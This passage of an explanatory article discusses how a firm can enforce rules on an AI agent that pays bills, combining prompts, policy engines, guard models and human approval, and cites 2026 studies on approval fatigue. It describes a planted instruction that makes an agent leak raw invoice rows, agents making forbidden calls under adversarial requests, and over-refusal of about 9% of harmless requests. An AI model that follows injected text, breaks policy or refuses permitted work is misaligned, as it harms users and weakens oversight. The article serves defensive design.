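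| R3, customer data | whether untrusted text and customer data influenced the email | no | a recursive rule over recorded events, which refuses |
| R4, bills that look wrong | the bill, earlier bills, judgement | no | a guard that can hold the payment, plus a coded limit on price increases |

All four rules concern tool calls, so the first question doesn't separate them. The third doesn't either, because the firm can't count on recovering a transfer or an email. But the firm can make some payments reversible. If the software holds every first payment to a new account until the next morning, somebody can cancel it before then. The delay helps only if somebody checks the waiting payments.

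### What SANS and AWS recommend

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises September 2026 guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, with three AWS specialists. They write, "The model is never the control." They call default deny at the tool layer the most critical pattern for securing agents. Under this pattern, a policy engine checks every tool call and refuses any that no rule allows. They name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as engines that can do this for a large organisation.

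AWS sells a service that enforces Cedar rules, so it profits if firms take this advice. The advice is still sound, because it applies Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle to tool calls, and a firm can follow it with someone else's engine. Baracaldo reaches much the same conclusion about strict rules.

Default deny does little for R4, because paying a forged bill and paying a real one use the same call. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is, and letting low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high. They also want the software to filter records by the user's permissions before the model receives them, and to keep backups that the agent's credentials can't reach. Such backups would make a deletion reversible.

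Anthropic gives similar advice about people: even with auto mode available, it recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### How much is a human confirmation worth?

R2 and R4 both fall back on a person, and recent studies suggest that people miss a large share of harmful requests. In Anthropic's test, paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people who have to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

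Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they read plans more carefully than single commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The figures come from a vendor arguing for its own automatic check, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. Somebody approving payments from their own account may do better.

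*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

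*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much improving the prompt helps. One of its examples is close to the firm's. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to the auditor, but a planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so nothing in the request shows that the report contains raw rows.

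The study assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| the arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
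| the same facts, with one statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information clearly went with better decisions. The gain from the single statement is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference from the plain log runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they made only 12 decisions each.

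Letting users set rules in advance may not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, one relied on a model's review, and one set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

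People with standing rules got an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than for people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The study shows that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to better decisions, but the three designs differ in several ways, so it can't show which difference caused the result.

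The firm should therefore ask rarely and make each question complete. Suppose ten bills of 200 euros arrive in a day. Under R2, the first two go through and the other eight each trigger a question. One screen could list all eight with their accounts and amounts, so that the user sees something closer to a plan instead of being interrupted eight times. It should also show whether each account number came from the user, the payment history or a bill. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that prompts to the user could show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions could require an additional confirmation.

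Repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of trust, according to the same study. This is a weakness in R1, because once a tired user has approved one payment to a fraudulent account, the account counts as "already paid" and R1 never applies to it again. An account should become known only after somebody has checked it independently, for example by calling the supplier on a number that isn't from the bill.

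### When is a prompt enough?

Building a check for every rule would waste effort. Suppose the firm has another agent that sorts internal meeting notes into folders. A mistake does little harm, anybody can move a note back, no outsider's text reaches the model, and the manager changes the categories every week. A sentence in the prompt is then the sensible choice, and the manager can rewrite it in a minute without a programmer.

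Prompts also work fairly well. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AWS AI Labs, tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 with requests designed to make it break a policy. Forbidden calls ran in 98.5% of episodes when the agent had not received the policy, and in 14.8% when the policy was in its prompt. Ordinary requests should lead to fewer violations. Even one failure in seven might be acceptable for sorting notes.

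All four conditions matter, though. Minor mistakes add up if an agent can make thousands of them overnight, and a single untrusted document gives an attacker a way to influence the agent. The conditions can also stop holding even if nobody changes the rules. If somebody connects the note-sorting agent to the firm's email, it will read outsiders' text and may be able to send the notes out. The firm should revisit the three questions whenever an agent gets a new tool.

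Frequent change is the weakest reason to keep a rule in a prompt. The user's instruction "don't pay Miller until I've spoken to them" may apply for only an afternoon, but Miller can still go on a list of suspended suppliers that the payment check reads. Adding the name takes no longer than typing the instruction, and compaction of the agent's context can't remove it.

### A layered design for the payments agent

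The firm could combine the forms like this:

1. The system prompt contains all four rules in plain language.
2. The agent gets only the tools and data it needs. Paying bills doesn't require the customer list, so a separate agent handles customer records.
3. A data file contains the daily limit, the suspended suppliers and the permitted email addresses. The agent can't edit it.
4. A policy engine checks R1 and R3, and a function checks R2 against the ledger. Both refuse if a fact is missing.
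5. A guard model compares each bill with earlier ones and applies R4. It can hold a payment but can't approve one that the other checks refuse.
6. A person decides about held payments and confirms those above the limit, on a screen outside the agent's control.
7. A separate program has the bank password. It pays only if the request matches exactly what the checks and the person approved, and it logs every decision.

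The second layer follows Rittenhouse and Johnson's advice that no single component should combine sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. It enforces most of R3, because an agent that never receives customer data can't email it to anyone. The firm still needs R3 for the agent that handles customer records and for any messages between the two agents.

R1 blocks the planted payment to XX-9051 even if the agent and the guard both accept the bill as genuine. It also blocks payment of a genuine bill from a new plumber until the user types an account number that they have checked. Only the guard can catch the forged 400-euro bill that names a regular supplier's real account.

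### Why keep the rules in the prompt as well?

Once other software enforces R1 to R3, repeating them in the prompt adds no guarantee, but it helps the agent plan to comply. An agent that knows R1 can ask for the plumber's account number at the start, instead of proposing the payment, being refused and having to work out why. In tests by Shang and colleagues, agents made at least one forbidden call in nearly every episode without the policy in the prompt, and in about one in seven with it. Avoiding refusals matters because agents often don't recover from them. Agents guarded by LEANGUARD went on to complete fewer than one in ten of the actions it had refused.

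Sapien applies this idea directly by adding the policy it generates, the code of its conditions and the reasons for them to the agent's input. AWS's gateway uses a simpler method. It leaves out of the tool list any tool that the rules always forbid, so the model never tries to call it. This works only for rules that block a whole tool, and not for a rule that requires confirmation above 500 euros, for example.

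Two studies that removed one part of a system at a time support combining written rules with code that checks them. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), removing the code that approves actions left task completion unchanged, but the agent broke more rules despite still having them in writing. Removing its stored knowledge of hidden rules and side effects did the most damage. *TellOnce* (2026) turns users' corrections of coding agents into rules. When given the relevant rules as text, an agent on one model violated 49.8% of users' preferences on one benchmark. When software also checked compliance and had the agent revise its output, violations fell to 34.7%, with similar task scores. These rules were preferences about how to work, not security rules, and asking an agent to revise its output is weaker enforcement than refusing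 to let it act.

Keeping the rules in the prompt has drawbacks. In tests by Shang and colleagues, the agent that had the policy refused about 9% of harmless requests, while the one without it refused none. An attacker who hijacks the agent also learns the rules, so R2 must not depend on the limit being secret. The limits in the prompt and the data file can also differ. If the bookkeeper raises the limit to 800 euros in the data file but the prompt still gives 500, the agent will keep asking for unnecessary confirmations. The software should therefore fill in the figure in the prompt from the same file that the payment check reads.
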